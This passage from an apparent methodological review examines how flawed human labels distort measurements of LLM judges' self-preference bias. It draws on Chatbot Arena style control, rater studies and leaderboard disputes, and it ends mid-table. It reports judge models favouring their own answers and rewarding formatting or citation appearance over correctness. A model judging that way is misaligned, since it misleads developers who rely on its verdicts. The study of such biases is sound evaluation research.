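The study did not measure self-preference, but similar weights would work for that. When a judge chooses its own answer, the judge could lose points in proportion to how strongly people agreed that the answer was worse. This requires labels from several people for each pair, but each arena battle has only one voter.

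A cruder option is to keep only the items on which everybody agrees. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) used 576 pairs of medical answers on which at least two clinicians had given the same overall preference. The model judge Gemma-4-31B agreed with the clinicians fairly well, with a kappa (corrected for chance, like alpha) of 0.58, or 0.72 without ties. But although the clinicians agreed on the overall winner, their kappa with one another on safety was only 0.31. Unanimous pairs are also likely to be the easy ones, so a judge that favours its own answers only when two answers are close in quality could look unbiased on them.

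### When more than one rating is right

A person's label may not capture their whole opinion, although pooling labels and using held-out raters both treat it as if it does. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas et al., 2025) studies cases in which a single rater would accept several ratings as correct. For instance, a comment may be toxic on one reading and harmless on another, or the instructions may leave "toxic" undefined. If the form allows only one answer, the rater has to pick one, and the data do not show that the rater would also have accepted another.

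Suppose half of the raters choose answer A and half choose answer B. They may all have liked both answers equally and picked at random, or they may be split into two camps with firm and opposite views. The votes are the same in both cases. The team proves that, in general, forced choices determine which answers raters found acceptable only if the task tells them what to do when several options fit, for example by offering a "tie" or "maybe" for exactly those cases.

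Guerdan's team argues that researchers should instead ask raters for a response set, meaning every rating they consider reasonable, and choose the judges that best match these sets. The team tried this on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial models. Judges chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than those chosen by response sets. In an example about toxic comments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched people's forced choices best and Mistral Small came second to last. Mistral Small was the best of the eight models in that comparison when judged by response sets, and Claude's decisions about which comments to filter out were 30% less consistent with people's.

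The problem arises because people and models choose differently when more than one answer is acceptable. On a task about the fluency of summaries, Guerdan and colleagues estimated how often a model that had answered "not fluent" would also have accepted "fluent". The estimates ranged from 10% to 53% across models. They could not estimate this for people because the existing datasets contain only forced choices, so they assumed a range of values similar to those of the models. The largest losses occur under only some of these assumptions. They say that collecting both forced choices and ratings that allow more than one answer for just 100 items would supply most of the missing information.

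### Do Arena users want different things?

If people have firm and different tastes, a ranking based on everyone's votes may suit few of them. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked 20 models separately for each of 115 Chatbot Arena users who had voted at least 25 times, and compared each ranking with the overall one. The average correlation was 0.43 with Elo ratings, which change a little after every comparison. It was 0.04 with the Bradley–Terry model, which finds the strengths that best explain all of a user's votes at once, and 57% of users had correlations below 0.1. The researchers conclude that many users' preferences differ fundamentally from the aggregate.

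Noise could produce much of this result. The average user asked 59 different questions, and each battle involves two models, so a typical user saw each of the 20 models in about six battles. A model that would win 60% of its battles with a user in the long run could easily win anywhere from 40% to 80% of those six, so even users with identical tastes would end up with quite different rankings.

The gap between the two methods also suggests noise, because both used the same votes and strong personal tastes should show up in both. With few battles, Elo ratings stay close to their starting value, whereas Bradley–Terry estimates can become extreme after a single win or loss. The confidence intervals describe the average over users and do not separate taste from chance within one user's votes. A simulation in which every user shares the overall preferences and casts the same number of votes would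 show how low the correlations fall by chance alone.

Some of the difference between users is probably real. Gârbacea and colleagues found that users' topics and writing style helped predict their rankings. But a programmer and a novelist may rank models differently because they ask different questions, even if they would agree about any pair of answers. Only repeated labels for the same pair can show a difference in taste, and arena votes do not provide them.

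### What a disagreement proves about the judge

When one answer is better, for instance because the other contains a false statement, a vote can be wrong. To show that a judge wrongly preferred its own answer, a researcher then needs evidence beyond a single vote, such as a fact-check or the agreement of several independent raters. Asking voters to reconsider gives weaker evidence. Zheng's participants were willing to change about a third of the votes that differed from GPT-4's, but they had just seen GPT-4's reasoning, which could have led some of them to abandon a sound choice.

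When raters disagree because their tastes differ, researchers need another test. Suppose that 60% of readers prefer short answers and 40% prefer detailed ones, and that a judge both writes and prefers detailed answers. If the answers are otherwise equal, scoring against the majority label will count the judge as wrong every time it picks its own answer over a short one, although 40% of readers would have made the same choice. The researcher should then check whether the judge prefers other models' detailed answers to short ones as often as it prefers its own. If it does, it has a minority taste but no bias towards its own work. It may still be a poor substitute for the readers, because most of them prefer short answers.

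A judge can be biased even when it chooses between equally acceptable answers, where no single choice is wrong. Suppose that in 100 pairs, people would find the judge's answer better in 30, the rival's better in 30, and either acceptable in 40. A judge that gets the 60 clear cases right and always picks its own answer in the other 40 will pick itself 70 times. If it split those 40 evenly, the rival would win about 20 more.

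Forced human votes can hide the difference between this judge and a fair one. Suppose people who have to choose pick the rival's answer in all 40 open cases, perhaps because it looks neater. A fair judge that splits the open cases evenly then agrees with all 30 votes for its own answers but only 50 of the 70 votes against them. Its bias would be 1 − 0.71 = 0.29 on the measure that Wataoka and colleagues used, although it has none. If people could mark the 40 pairs as ties, the researcher would only have to count how often each judge picks its own answer in those pairs, which would be about 20 times for the fair judge and 40 for the biased one.

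## Experiments on what sways human raters

Raters can agree and still all be wrong, because they may like the same irrelevant feature of a text. Researchers can test for this by changing one feature, keeping the rest of the text as similar as possible, and checking whether people's verdicts change.

The earlier formula for biased labels implies that a judge's measured self-preference bias will be too low if human raters overrate the judge's own answers, and too high if they overrate the rival's.

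### Factual errors that raters miss

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested whether confident wording makes people miss mistakes. They asked five language models for summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and added a hidden instruction about tone. One version asked for an authoritative and persuasive response, and another for a cautious and uncertain one. Two more asked for simple or complex language. Crowdworkers who could not see the instruction then marked the errors in each output. Their guidelines told them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The three researchers also checked a sample of 300 outputs themselves for each type of error. Leaving out refusals to answer, the shares of outputs with factual errors were:

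| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive outputs, but the researchers found the most errors there. The researchers checked only about 60 outputs per style, so the difference between their error rates of 12.5% and 24.6% could be chance. The crowdworkers' rate was lower than the researchers' by 5 percentage points for cautious text and 22 for assertive text, and this pattern is harder to dismiss as chance. However, the researchers knew what they were testing and almost certainly noticed the tone, which may have affected their counts. Complex language had no such effect on the crowdworkers' count of factual errors.

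Carelessness does not explain this well. In a first experiment with a similar set-up, Hosking and colleagues included responses written for a different request, and raters scored these below the proper response more than 97% of the time. But the raters also marked the misplaced responses as containing more factual errors, even though answering the wrong request does not make a statement less true. A bad overall impression apparently affected the ratings of specific qualities. When annotators score several qualities separately, as they did in *Play Favorites*, the scores may therefore be less independent than they appear.

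Pooling labels can cause more errors to be missed. The team took the most common answer among the raters, typically four per output, and averaged ties. If each rater independently notices an error 20% of the time, the pooled label records it only about 10% of the time, because a lone rater who notices it is outvoted. More raters would lower the figure further.

Confident outputs also received higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Confidence may have raised the scores, or good outputs may have sounded more confident. The cautious instruction produced the lowest-rated outputs, but it also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, which would lower scores anyway. If raters reward confidence itself, measurements based on their labels will understate the bias of a judge that writes more assertively than its rivals and overstate the bias of one that writes more cautiously. One easy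 remedy is to have raters look for specific errors before they give an overall score. Raters who did this gave scores that tracked nearly every type of error more closely.

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, measured how much an error costs an answer compared with other flaws. GPT-4 wrote twelve versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, and the researchers edited them by hand so that each had the intended flaws. For a question about coping with stress, the version with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day. The judges were 377 crowdworkers, 20 people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, GPT-4 and Claude-1. They compared the versions in pairs, which gave these Elo ratings:

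| Version | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| No factual errors, bad grammar | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

The last three versions also had about 100 words. The crowd rated answers with major factual errors above short correct ones, and slightly above correct ones with bad grammar. The experts rated the answers with major errors far below both, though their ratings are rough because they come from only 200 comparisons, or about 33 for each version. Asking about accuracy separately did not help the crowd much, as short answers with major errors still scored 955 and short correct ones 963.

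By the usual Elo formula, the correct long answer would beat the one with major errors 59% of the time with the crowd, 83% with the experts and 97% with GPT-4. Suppose GPT-4 judges its own correct answers against a rival's answers with errors like these. It would pick its own 97% of the time and the crowd would pick them 59% of the time, so measured against the crowd's labels, GPT-4 would falsely appear to favor itself by 38 percentage points. With the experts' labels, the false excess would be 14 points. If GPT-4's answers had the errors instead, the crowd would still pick them 41% of the time, so GPT-4 could wrongly pick its own answers just as often and look unbiased.

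When human raters miss errors, their labels therefore exaggerate the self-preference bias of judges that write accurately and hide that of judges that write inaccurately. Random voting errors produce the same pattern, but collecting more votes from the same crowd would not remove the effect of missed errors. GPT-4's verdicts were also unreliable, since it preferred answers with major factual errors to answers with bad grammar, a mistake that the experts' labels would have exposed.

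### Format and citations

Lists and bold type are easier to notice than factual errors, and some models use them more than others. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) counted such features in the answers that people and GPT-4 preferred and rejected. The human choices came from 49,865 Chatbot Arena votes, and GPT-4's from about 170,000 comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions.

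| Share of answers with the feature | People: preferred / rejected | GPT-4: preferred / rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Bold type | 7.6% / 4.5% | 42.8% / 16.8% |
| Lists | 38.8% / 31.7% | 61.7% / 50.0% |
| Exclamation marks | 18.5% / 15.8% | 23.3% / 21.8% |
| Links | 1.2% / 1.1% | 1.6% / 1.3% |
| Emojis | 0.7% / 0.6% | 2.0% / 1.4% |

Zhang's team concludes that GPT-4 usually has stronger format preferences than people do, and that people do not share its preference for emojis and links. But in the team's data, people also slightly favored answers with emojis and links, and they showed a larger difference than GPT-4 on exclamation marks. People and GPT-4 were also choosing between different answers. In addition, a model that uses more lists may write better answers, in which case the winning answers would contain more lists even if nobody cared about them.

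Zhang and colleagues' experiment avoids these problems, but it tested only models. For each feature, they made 200 pairs of answers that were identical except for that feature. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold type 89.5% of the time, the one with links 87.25%, the one with emojis 86.75% and the one with a list 75.75%. The most similar test with human raters is in *Judging the Judges*, where two raters compared plain and formatted answers in 30 pairs and barely agreed.

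When human raters and a judge model like the same formatting, their agreement is easy to mistake for accurate judgment. GPT-4 Turbo picks its own answer about 90% of the time when that answer uses bold type and the other has the same content. Suppose, for illustration, that people would pick the bold version 60% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo would then pick its own answer 30 points more often than people do. Against the correct standard of 50%, the excess would be 40 points, none of it due to authorship, so people's liking for bold type would hide 10 points.

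Citations may also sway readers of answers to scientific questions. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed existing human choices rather than running an experiment on people. The larger of their two datasets, SciArena, has 12,249 comparisons judged by 102 researchers. The smaller, ResearchQA, has 169 comparisons judged by 31 annotators with PhD-level training. Four open models (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Skywork) then judged the same pairs. The team used regressions to estimate how each feature of an answer's citations related to its chance of winning, controlling for length and for how much content the other answer lacked.

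On SciArena, people and models both preferred answers that drew on a wider range of sources, but the models' preference was stronger. An increase of one standard deviation in that range was associated with a chance of winning that was 1.8 points higher among people and 5.2 to 7.5 points higher among the models. Answers with a large number of citations were slightly less likely to win among people (−3.5 points) and much less likely to win with Skywork (−12.8 points), while Gemma and Qwen showed no clear preference.

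People and models differed more on ResearchQA, where some answers had in-text citations that did not match the reference list. People were 10.1 points less likely to choose an answer for each standard deviation of mismatch, while the models showed no comparable penalty. Only the human annotators could open the cited sources. However, every ResearchQA comparison used answers from the same two models, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. If one of them made more mismatches and was also worse in other ways, the regression could attribute some of the effect of those other flaws to the citations.

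Hou and colleagues experimented on the model judges by damaging the reference list of one answer in each pair. Wrong publication years and scrambled titles made all four judges less likely to choose that answer, by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Incorrect past years lowered the answer's chances more than future years did, even though future years are impossible. This suggests that the judges respond to how a reference list looks without reliably checking whether it makes sense.

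If people dislike long strings of citations for no good reason, their labels exaggerate the self-preference bias of a judge that cites a lot and hide the bias of a judge that cites little. But surplus citations may make an answer worse, in which case the human labels are right. Models favor varied sources more than people do, which is probably the bigger problem. A judge whose own answers cite more varied sources would pick those answers several points more often than people do, and would look self-preferring even though it favors other models' well-sourced answers just as much.

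### Expert readers and general readers

Two groups of people can give opposite labels to the same pairs of texts. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had 28 writers, nearly all current or former students of master's programmes in creative writing, imitate the styles of 50 well-known authors in excerpts of 200 to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were given the same instructions. The writers then judged one another's excerpts against the models', as did 131 college-educated readers from Prolific. Nobody knew which excerpts came from a model. Three writers and five Prolific readers judged each of 150 pairs, and the majority in each group determined that group's label.

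The experts preferred the human excerpt in 124 pairs (82.7%), while the general readers preferred it in 66 (44.0%). The two sets of labels therefore disagree on at least 58 pairs, 39% of the total. A judge that matched all of the general readers' labels would pick the machine's text 84 times and show no bias relative to those labels. The experts picked the machine's text only 26 times, so the same judge would show an excess of 39 percentage points relative to theirs.

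General readers preferred the AI writing in 84 of 150 pairs, which is close enough to half to be chance, although the paper's abstract calls their preference consistent. In the larger version of the study, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, general readers favoured the models on writing quality but had no clear preference on how well an excerpt captured the author's style. Trained readers still strongly favoured the human writers on style.

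The disagreement between experts and general readers mostly disappeared when Chakrabarty and Dhillon trained GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 of the authors, one author at a time. Experts preferred the machine's text in 62.2% of the 90 resulting pairs, and general readers in 68.9%. Researchers therefore can't assume that a gap between expert and public labels measured on one kind of machine text will hold for another.

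One reason to trust the experts more is that they agreed with one another far better, with kappas of 0.41 to 0.67 for writing quality, against 0.07 to 0.22 among the general readers. The experts also explained their choices in terms of the narrator's point of view, imagery and rhythm, while general readers mostly praised text that flowed and was easy to follow. One general reader complained about the long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, which was the wrong standard for an imitation task because Wallace is known for long sentences. If model judges also reward easy, predictable prose, using such readers' labels as the reference would hide a bias that the experts' labels would reveal.

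But experts can agree because they share a prejudice. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* compared readers' choices with scores from a program that detects machine-written text. Trained readers liked an excerpt less the more machine-like its score was, while general readers did not mark it down. The density of clichés explained only about 16% of this effect. The trained readers may have disliked other weaknesses typical of machine prose, or they may have recognised the prose as machine-written and marked it down for that reason. The change after the model's extra training fits either explanation, since the program then flagged 3% of the machine excerpts instead of 97%.

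If the experts were marking down text they recognised as machine-made, their labels would exaggerate a judge's bias towards its own writing over a person's. In a comparison between two models, this prejudice would largely cancel out if both models' texts were equally recognisable.

### Raters who ask a chatbot

Human labels are an independent check on models only if people produce them. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, asked 161 Prolific workers to summarise scientific abstracts and used a trained classifier to estimate that about a third had a model do it. In a second study with 720 workers, asking them not to use a model and showing the abstract as an image cut the estimated rate from 27.6% to 15.9%. Of 31 workers whose speed or pasted text showed they had used a model, only 11 admitted it.

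The problem is familiar to researchers who run such studies. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed workers using language models, and 58 had used such studies to evaluate model outputs. Six of the 44 had kept the suspect answers in their data without treating them differently. The true rate may be higher than 44%, because the most experienced researchers reported the problem more often. (Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.)

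Both sources are about writing, and choosing between two answers takes less effort than writing a summary. Veselovsky and colleagues expect chatbot use to spread to multiple-choice tasks but did not measure it there. Evidence about people paid to help train models is mostly anecdotal. A news article reposted by the forum user Infrapink quotes two anonymous workers who admit to using chatbots for such tasks. One of them was later promoted to catch others doing it. A rater who has to read two long answers, check their facts and justify a choice has a motive to use a chatbot. This would also be harder to detect than with summaries, because a click has no writing style to examine.

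When raters copy a model's verdicts, its preferences enter the reference labels. Suppose unaided raters would correctly choose a judge's own answers in 50 of 100 pairs, and the judge chooses them in 65. Its bias is 15 points. If a third of the labels are secretly copied from the judge, its answers win 55 pairs in the reference and the measured bias falls to 10. If that third is copied from the rival model instead, and the rival favours its own answers equally strongly, the judge's answers win only 45 pairs and its measured bias rises to 20. A chatbot that many raters copy would therefore look less biased than it is, and its competitors would look more biased.

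Pooling several raters' labels only partly protects against raters who copy a model's verdict. If each of three raters has a one-in-three chance of copying the same model, at least two of them will do so on 26% of the items, and the majority label will then be the model's verdict. On another 44%, exactly one rater copies, and the model's verdict breaks the tie if the other two disagree. Copied verdicts also match each other, so copying can raise Krippendorff's alpha and make the labels look more reliable even though fewer of them reflect human judgment.

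## What arena votes reveal about the people who cast them

Experiments on human raters change one feature of a text at a time, but they use a few hundred raters at most. Chatbot Arena had collected 1.8 million votes by August 2024, but its visitors ask whatever they like, and nobody controls how long or how cheerful the answers are. If long answers win more often, voters may like length, or the better models may simply write more. Because the votes are observational, researchers have to use statistics to separate such explanations.

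### How votes become scores

The leaderboard uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model i a single strength βᵢ. The probability that model i beats model j depends only on the difference:

P(i beats j) = σ(βᵢ − βⱼ),

where σ is again the logistic function. To estimate the strengths, Arena runs a logistic regression with one row per vote. The row contains +1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for all the others, and the outcome is 1 if the left-hand model won. The fitted coefficients are the strengths. Arena rescales them to the usual Elo scale, on which a lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning.

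When each model is rated with a single number, odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, the predicted odds that A beats C are 6 to 1, even if no voter has compared the two. This greatly reduces the number of votes needed, but the prediction can fail if the voters or their questions change between comparisons.

### Style control

In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the research group that then ran the site added four terms to the regression, for the length of the answers and for their numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists:

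P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + w₄z₄).

Each z is the difference between the two answers on one style feature, such as length, divided by the sum of their values and then put on a common scale. Before scaling, a 20-token gap gives 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. Each weight w measures how strongly voters respond to that feature, and the strengths β now estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same style.

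Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold type. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual after such scaling, an answer one standard deviation longer gains about 43 points, which would raise its chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to 56%. Without the length term, the weight for lists was 0.111, so much of the apparent preference for lists was probably a preference for length.

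The ranks of some models changed a good deal (several models can share a rank):

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

LMSYS lists Llama 3.1 405B among the models that rose substantially, but its overall rank did not change, and it rose only from fourth to third on hard prompts. Formatting also mattered more for some models than its small weights suggest. Controlling for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus up two places, while controlling for formatting alone moved it up eight. The eight-place rise probably overstates the effect of formatting, because a regression that omits length attributes part of length's effect to formatting.

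LMSYS warned that length may correlate with quality. For example, when a question needs reasoning, an answer that explains its steps is longer and may also be better, and the regression can't show which of the two the voter rewarded. The group planned randomised trials to find out.

In 2025 Arena extended the method to tone. It used Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort answers into five classes from very negative to very positive, then added terms for these classes and for the number of emojis to the regression. With these terms included, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. These are raw win rates, so they also reflect how strong the models that wrote the very positive answers were.

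Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, in 54% of cases. Arena suspects this is because some users asked a model to "roast" them. A correction that treats tone as separate from quality would penalise the model for following those users' instructions.

### Voters became harder to please

Arena voters can also reject both answers, and they did so more often over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of unchanged models, which were either dated versions published by the developer or models with fixed public weights. Within the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. The share rose in all 14 pairs that had at least 50 votes in both an early and a late period, and from 15.5% to 23.3% across them overall.

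New voters with higher standards could have caused this, so the team followed individual voters, identified by network address. Among those active for at least a month, the share rose by 1.90 points a month. When the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart, the share rose by 2.30 points a month, though this figure is based on only 11,642 votes. Voters who arrived later were also harsher on their first recorded vote.

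The main rival explanation is that questions got harder. The data don't include the prompts themselves, but they include each prompt's language and several ratings of its difficulty, and controlling for these hardly changed the trend. On easy English prompts without follow-up questions, the rise was still 1.30 points a month. Chen and colleagues think that voters' standards rose as models improved. A voter who had just seen a strong model was no harsher on the next pair, so any such change must build up slowly. The votes can't show whether people demanded more or had become better at spotting flaws.

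From January to August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points, but the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner showed no trend (0.00 points a month, with a 95% interval of about two points either way for the whole period). The stronger model's share was less stable in 2023. At one point it fell to 9.4 points below its May level, although those months had few votes and a small set of early models.

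A study of self-preference can therefore go wrong if it uses absolute human ratings collected at different times. Suppose people rejected 17% of a rival model's outputs in January and 27% of the judge's equally good outputs in July, because their standards had risen. That increase is roughly six months of drift at the rate for Arena pairs. A judge with a constant standard would reject 17% of both. Compared with the human labels, it would seem to favor its own outputs by 10 points, though the entire gap would be due to when the ratings were collected.

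Absolute ratings therefore need a date and some fixed items that raters judge again in every period. In this example, if rejections of the fixed items also rise by 10 points between January and July, the researcher can subtract those 10 points. Chen and colleagues tested a version of this on 18 unchanged models. For each model, they estimated the monthly drift from pairs that did not include that model and subtracted the drift from its results. The average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

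Pairwise labels are safer, but the drift can affect them through ties. Some rankings, including the one in this study, count a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each model. Suppose the stronger model always gets 66.5% of the votes that name a winner, and the share of such votes falls from 70% to 56%. If the rest count as half wins, its win rate falls from 61.6% to 59.2%. Now suppose this model is also the judge and has to name a winner every time. If it chooses itself 66.5% of the time, it agrees with the voters who named a winner, but it will appear to inflate its win rate by 5 points at first and 7 points later. Leaving out ties and "both are bad" votes removes this error.

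### Private tests and uneven sampling

Published scores also depend on how the site treats developers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

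Choosing the highest of several scores inflates the result even if the model versions are identical, because each score contains random error. The team submitted two identical copies of a Cohere vision model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a 95% interval of about ±21 points, so the standard error was about 11 points. With errors of that size, the best of ten identical copies would score about 17 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 22 points.

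LMArena, the company running the site by then, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two scores differed by no more than statistical noise. That is correct, but choosing the highest-scoring version favors those that noise has pushed up. LMArena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and pointed out that it fades as new votes arrive. It also rejected a simulated gain of 100 points because the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread of quality between versions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives the simulated gain as about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 for twenty in another. If the versions differ in quality, part of the gain comes from releasing a better model, which LMArena considers a benefit of testing.

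The two sides also disagreed about access. Singh and colleagues found that single models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while the highest figure for Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%. LMArena answered that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience. It also objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models' share of the data because that figure left out models such as Llama. LMArena put the share at 40.9%. The two figures differ mostly because they define "open" differently. The paper's own estimates, 29.7% for models with public weights and 8.9% for fully open ones, add up to 38.6%.

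The site has since changed some of its rules. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), every developer may test several versions privately, but scores from these tests are preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. Arena also reweights the votes in the regression to offset uneven sampling.

The inflated scores mainly affect self-preference studies that compare a judge's ranking with the leaderboard. If a model's published score is 17 points too high, voters appear to prefer it 52.4% of the time over a model they actually like equally well, which can hide 2.4 percentage points of bias when the same model acts as judge. Studies that use individual votes avoid this problem, but uneven sampling still affects them. Random voting errors make a judge look more biased when its own answers are usually better, so the same judge will appear more biased if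 the site has paired it mostly with weaker models.

Developers also receive conversations from the site, and Singh and colleagues tested the effect of training on them. They trained three copies of a small model, using 0%, 30% or 70% arena data. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons, respectively, against a Llama model on a test built from arena questions. Their scores hardly changed on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. LMArena objected that a model judge, not people, had decided the comparisons, so the gains may not carry over to real votes.

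If they do carry over, arena votes become a less independent reference. A developer that trains on these votes may teach its model to write what voters like and to reward the same things when it acts as judge. Comparing the judge with the votes would then miss part of the bias, as it does for any taste that the judge and the voters share.

### Votes on models from the same family

A single score per model works less well for close relatives. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, added a multiplier k to the Bradley–Terry formula:

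P(i beats j) = σ(k(βᵢ − βⱼ)).

For unrelated models, k is 1 by definition. In 1.8 million arena votes, excluding ties, k was 1.37 for two versions of the same model, 1.26 for two model sizes from the same generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same developer. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 non-tied votes against Llama 3 8B, compared with the 60.3% predicted from the two models' results against other opponents.

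Voters also called ties more often between versions of the same model (44% of comparisons) than between unrelated models (35%). Among votes that weren't ties, the results were more lopsided when the answers were more similarly worded. A plausible explanation is that similar answers share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so voters decide on the few details that differ, or call a tie if none matter.

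The leaderboard order barely changes when Bakshi and colleagues correct for this, because most votes are between unrelated models. The correction matters more when a model judges its own answers against those of a model from the same family. Suppose Llama 3 70B prefers its own answers to the 8B model's 64.7% of the time, the same rate as voters. If the researcher takes the expected win rate from published scores instead of direct votes between the two models, the 70B model may appear to favour itself by about 4 points, even though it agrees with voters. The 8B model, if it also matched the voters, would appear to underrate itself by the same amount.

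Human votes can also favour a model family. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of ordinary chats with a single model into battles, in which two randomly chosen models answer the user's next message. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports two biases in these votes, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the organisation whose model wrote the earlier replies. Arena now corrects for both in the regression.

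The second of these may not be entirely a bias. People who chose to chat with a Claude model may like how Claude models write, and another Claude model may continue the conversation more smoothly. But if a study of family bias used the uncorrected votes, its human baseline would already favor the family, at least where a model from that family wrote the earlier replies. A Claude judge would then look less biased towards Claude models than it is.

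### Whether to correct votes for style

Correcting arena votes for style can change whether a model judge appears to favor itself. In August 2024, the correction moved GPT-4o-mini from sixth to eleventh on the leaderboard and Claude 3 Opus from sixteenth to tenth. If GPT-4o-mini had ranked itself sixth, it would have appeared to favor itself only by the corrected leaderboard, while Claude 3 Opus ranking itself tenth would have appeared to do so only by the original.

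The same thing happens with win rates. Suppose a judge's answers are one standard deviation longer than a rival's in every pair, and voters prefer them 60% of the time while the judge picks them 68% of the time. Voters give the extra length a weight of 0.249, as in the LMSYS regression, and the judge is assumed to give it 0.45. Subtracting the weight from a rate's log-odds and converting the result back to a percentage corrects the rate for length. The voters' 60% is 0.405 in log-odds, and 0.405 − 0.249 = 0.156, which converts back to 53.9%.

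| Comparison | Voters pick the judge's answer | Judge picks its own answer | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 60.0% | 68.0% | 8 |
| Voters corrected for length | 53.9% | 68.0% | 14 |
| Voters and judge corrected for length | 53.9% | 57.5% | 4 |

All three figures are valid, but they measure different things. The 8 points measure how far the judge departs from users' choices, which is relevant if the judge is meant to replace those users, as Wataoka and colleagues assume. The 14 points come from treating every win due to length as undeserved, whether voters or the judge awarded it. The 4 points remain after removing the effect of length on both voters and the judge. This figure is the closest to a measure of favouritism towards the judge's own writing, although it still includes the effect of any other feature that the judge rewards more than voters do.

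Correcting only the voters has the opposite effect when the judge's answers are shorter than the rival's by the same amount. The voters' corrected rate rises from 60% to 65.8%, and the judge's excess shrinks from 8 points to 2.

These figures depend on whether length counts as quality. If half of the voters' reward for length was really a reward for fuller explanations, only half of the weight should be removed, which would put the voters' rate at 57.0% and the judge's excess at 11 points. Arena votes can't be used to determine the right share, and LMSYS acknowledged that the choice of what to control for is "to some extent up to our interpretation". Researchers can report the result with and without the correction. If the judge favours itself either way, the finding does not depend on that choice.

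The right correction for style may also differ between tasks. In August 2025 Arena noticed that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, and it returned the search leaderboard to plain Bradley–Terry scores while it studied the difference. A style weight estimated from chat could therefore correct too much or too little in a study of another task.

Style control also does not correct the labels for individual answers. It estimates how often voters would prefer one model's answers if both models wrote in the same style, but not which votes would have changed. Researchers can use it to adjust a win rate, but to check a judge vote by vote, they need to match the answers' length and formatting and have people compare them again.

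## Studies that replace human labels with another reference

Because human labels are imperfect, several teams have measured self-preference against a different reference. They used only questions with checkable answers, used other models' verdicts, or compared only answers of about equal quality. Teams that used models as the reference usually had people check that it worked.

### Answers that a program can check

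On a verifiable task, an answer key or a program determines which answer is right. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen and colleagues used 500 mathematics problems, 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and programming exercises with automatic tests. Eleven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models judged their own answers against those of seven opponents, from small open models to GPT-4o. All the judges faced the same opponents, so none could look more self-preferring just because its opponents were weaker.

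The team calculated two rates from the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. The legitimate share is how often a judge's own answer was correct when the judge picked it. The harmful rate is how often the judge picked its own answer when that answer was wrong.

| Judge | Task | Legitimate share | Harmful rate |
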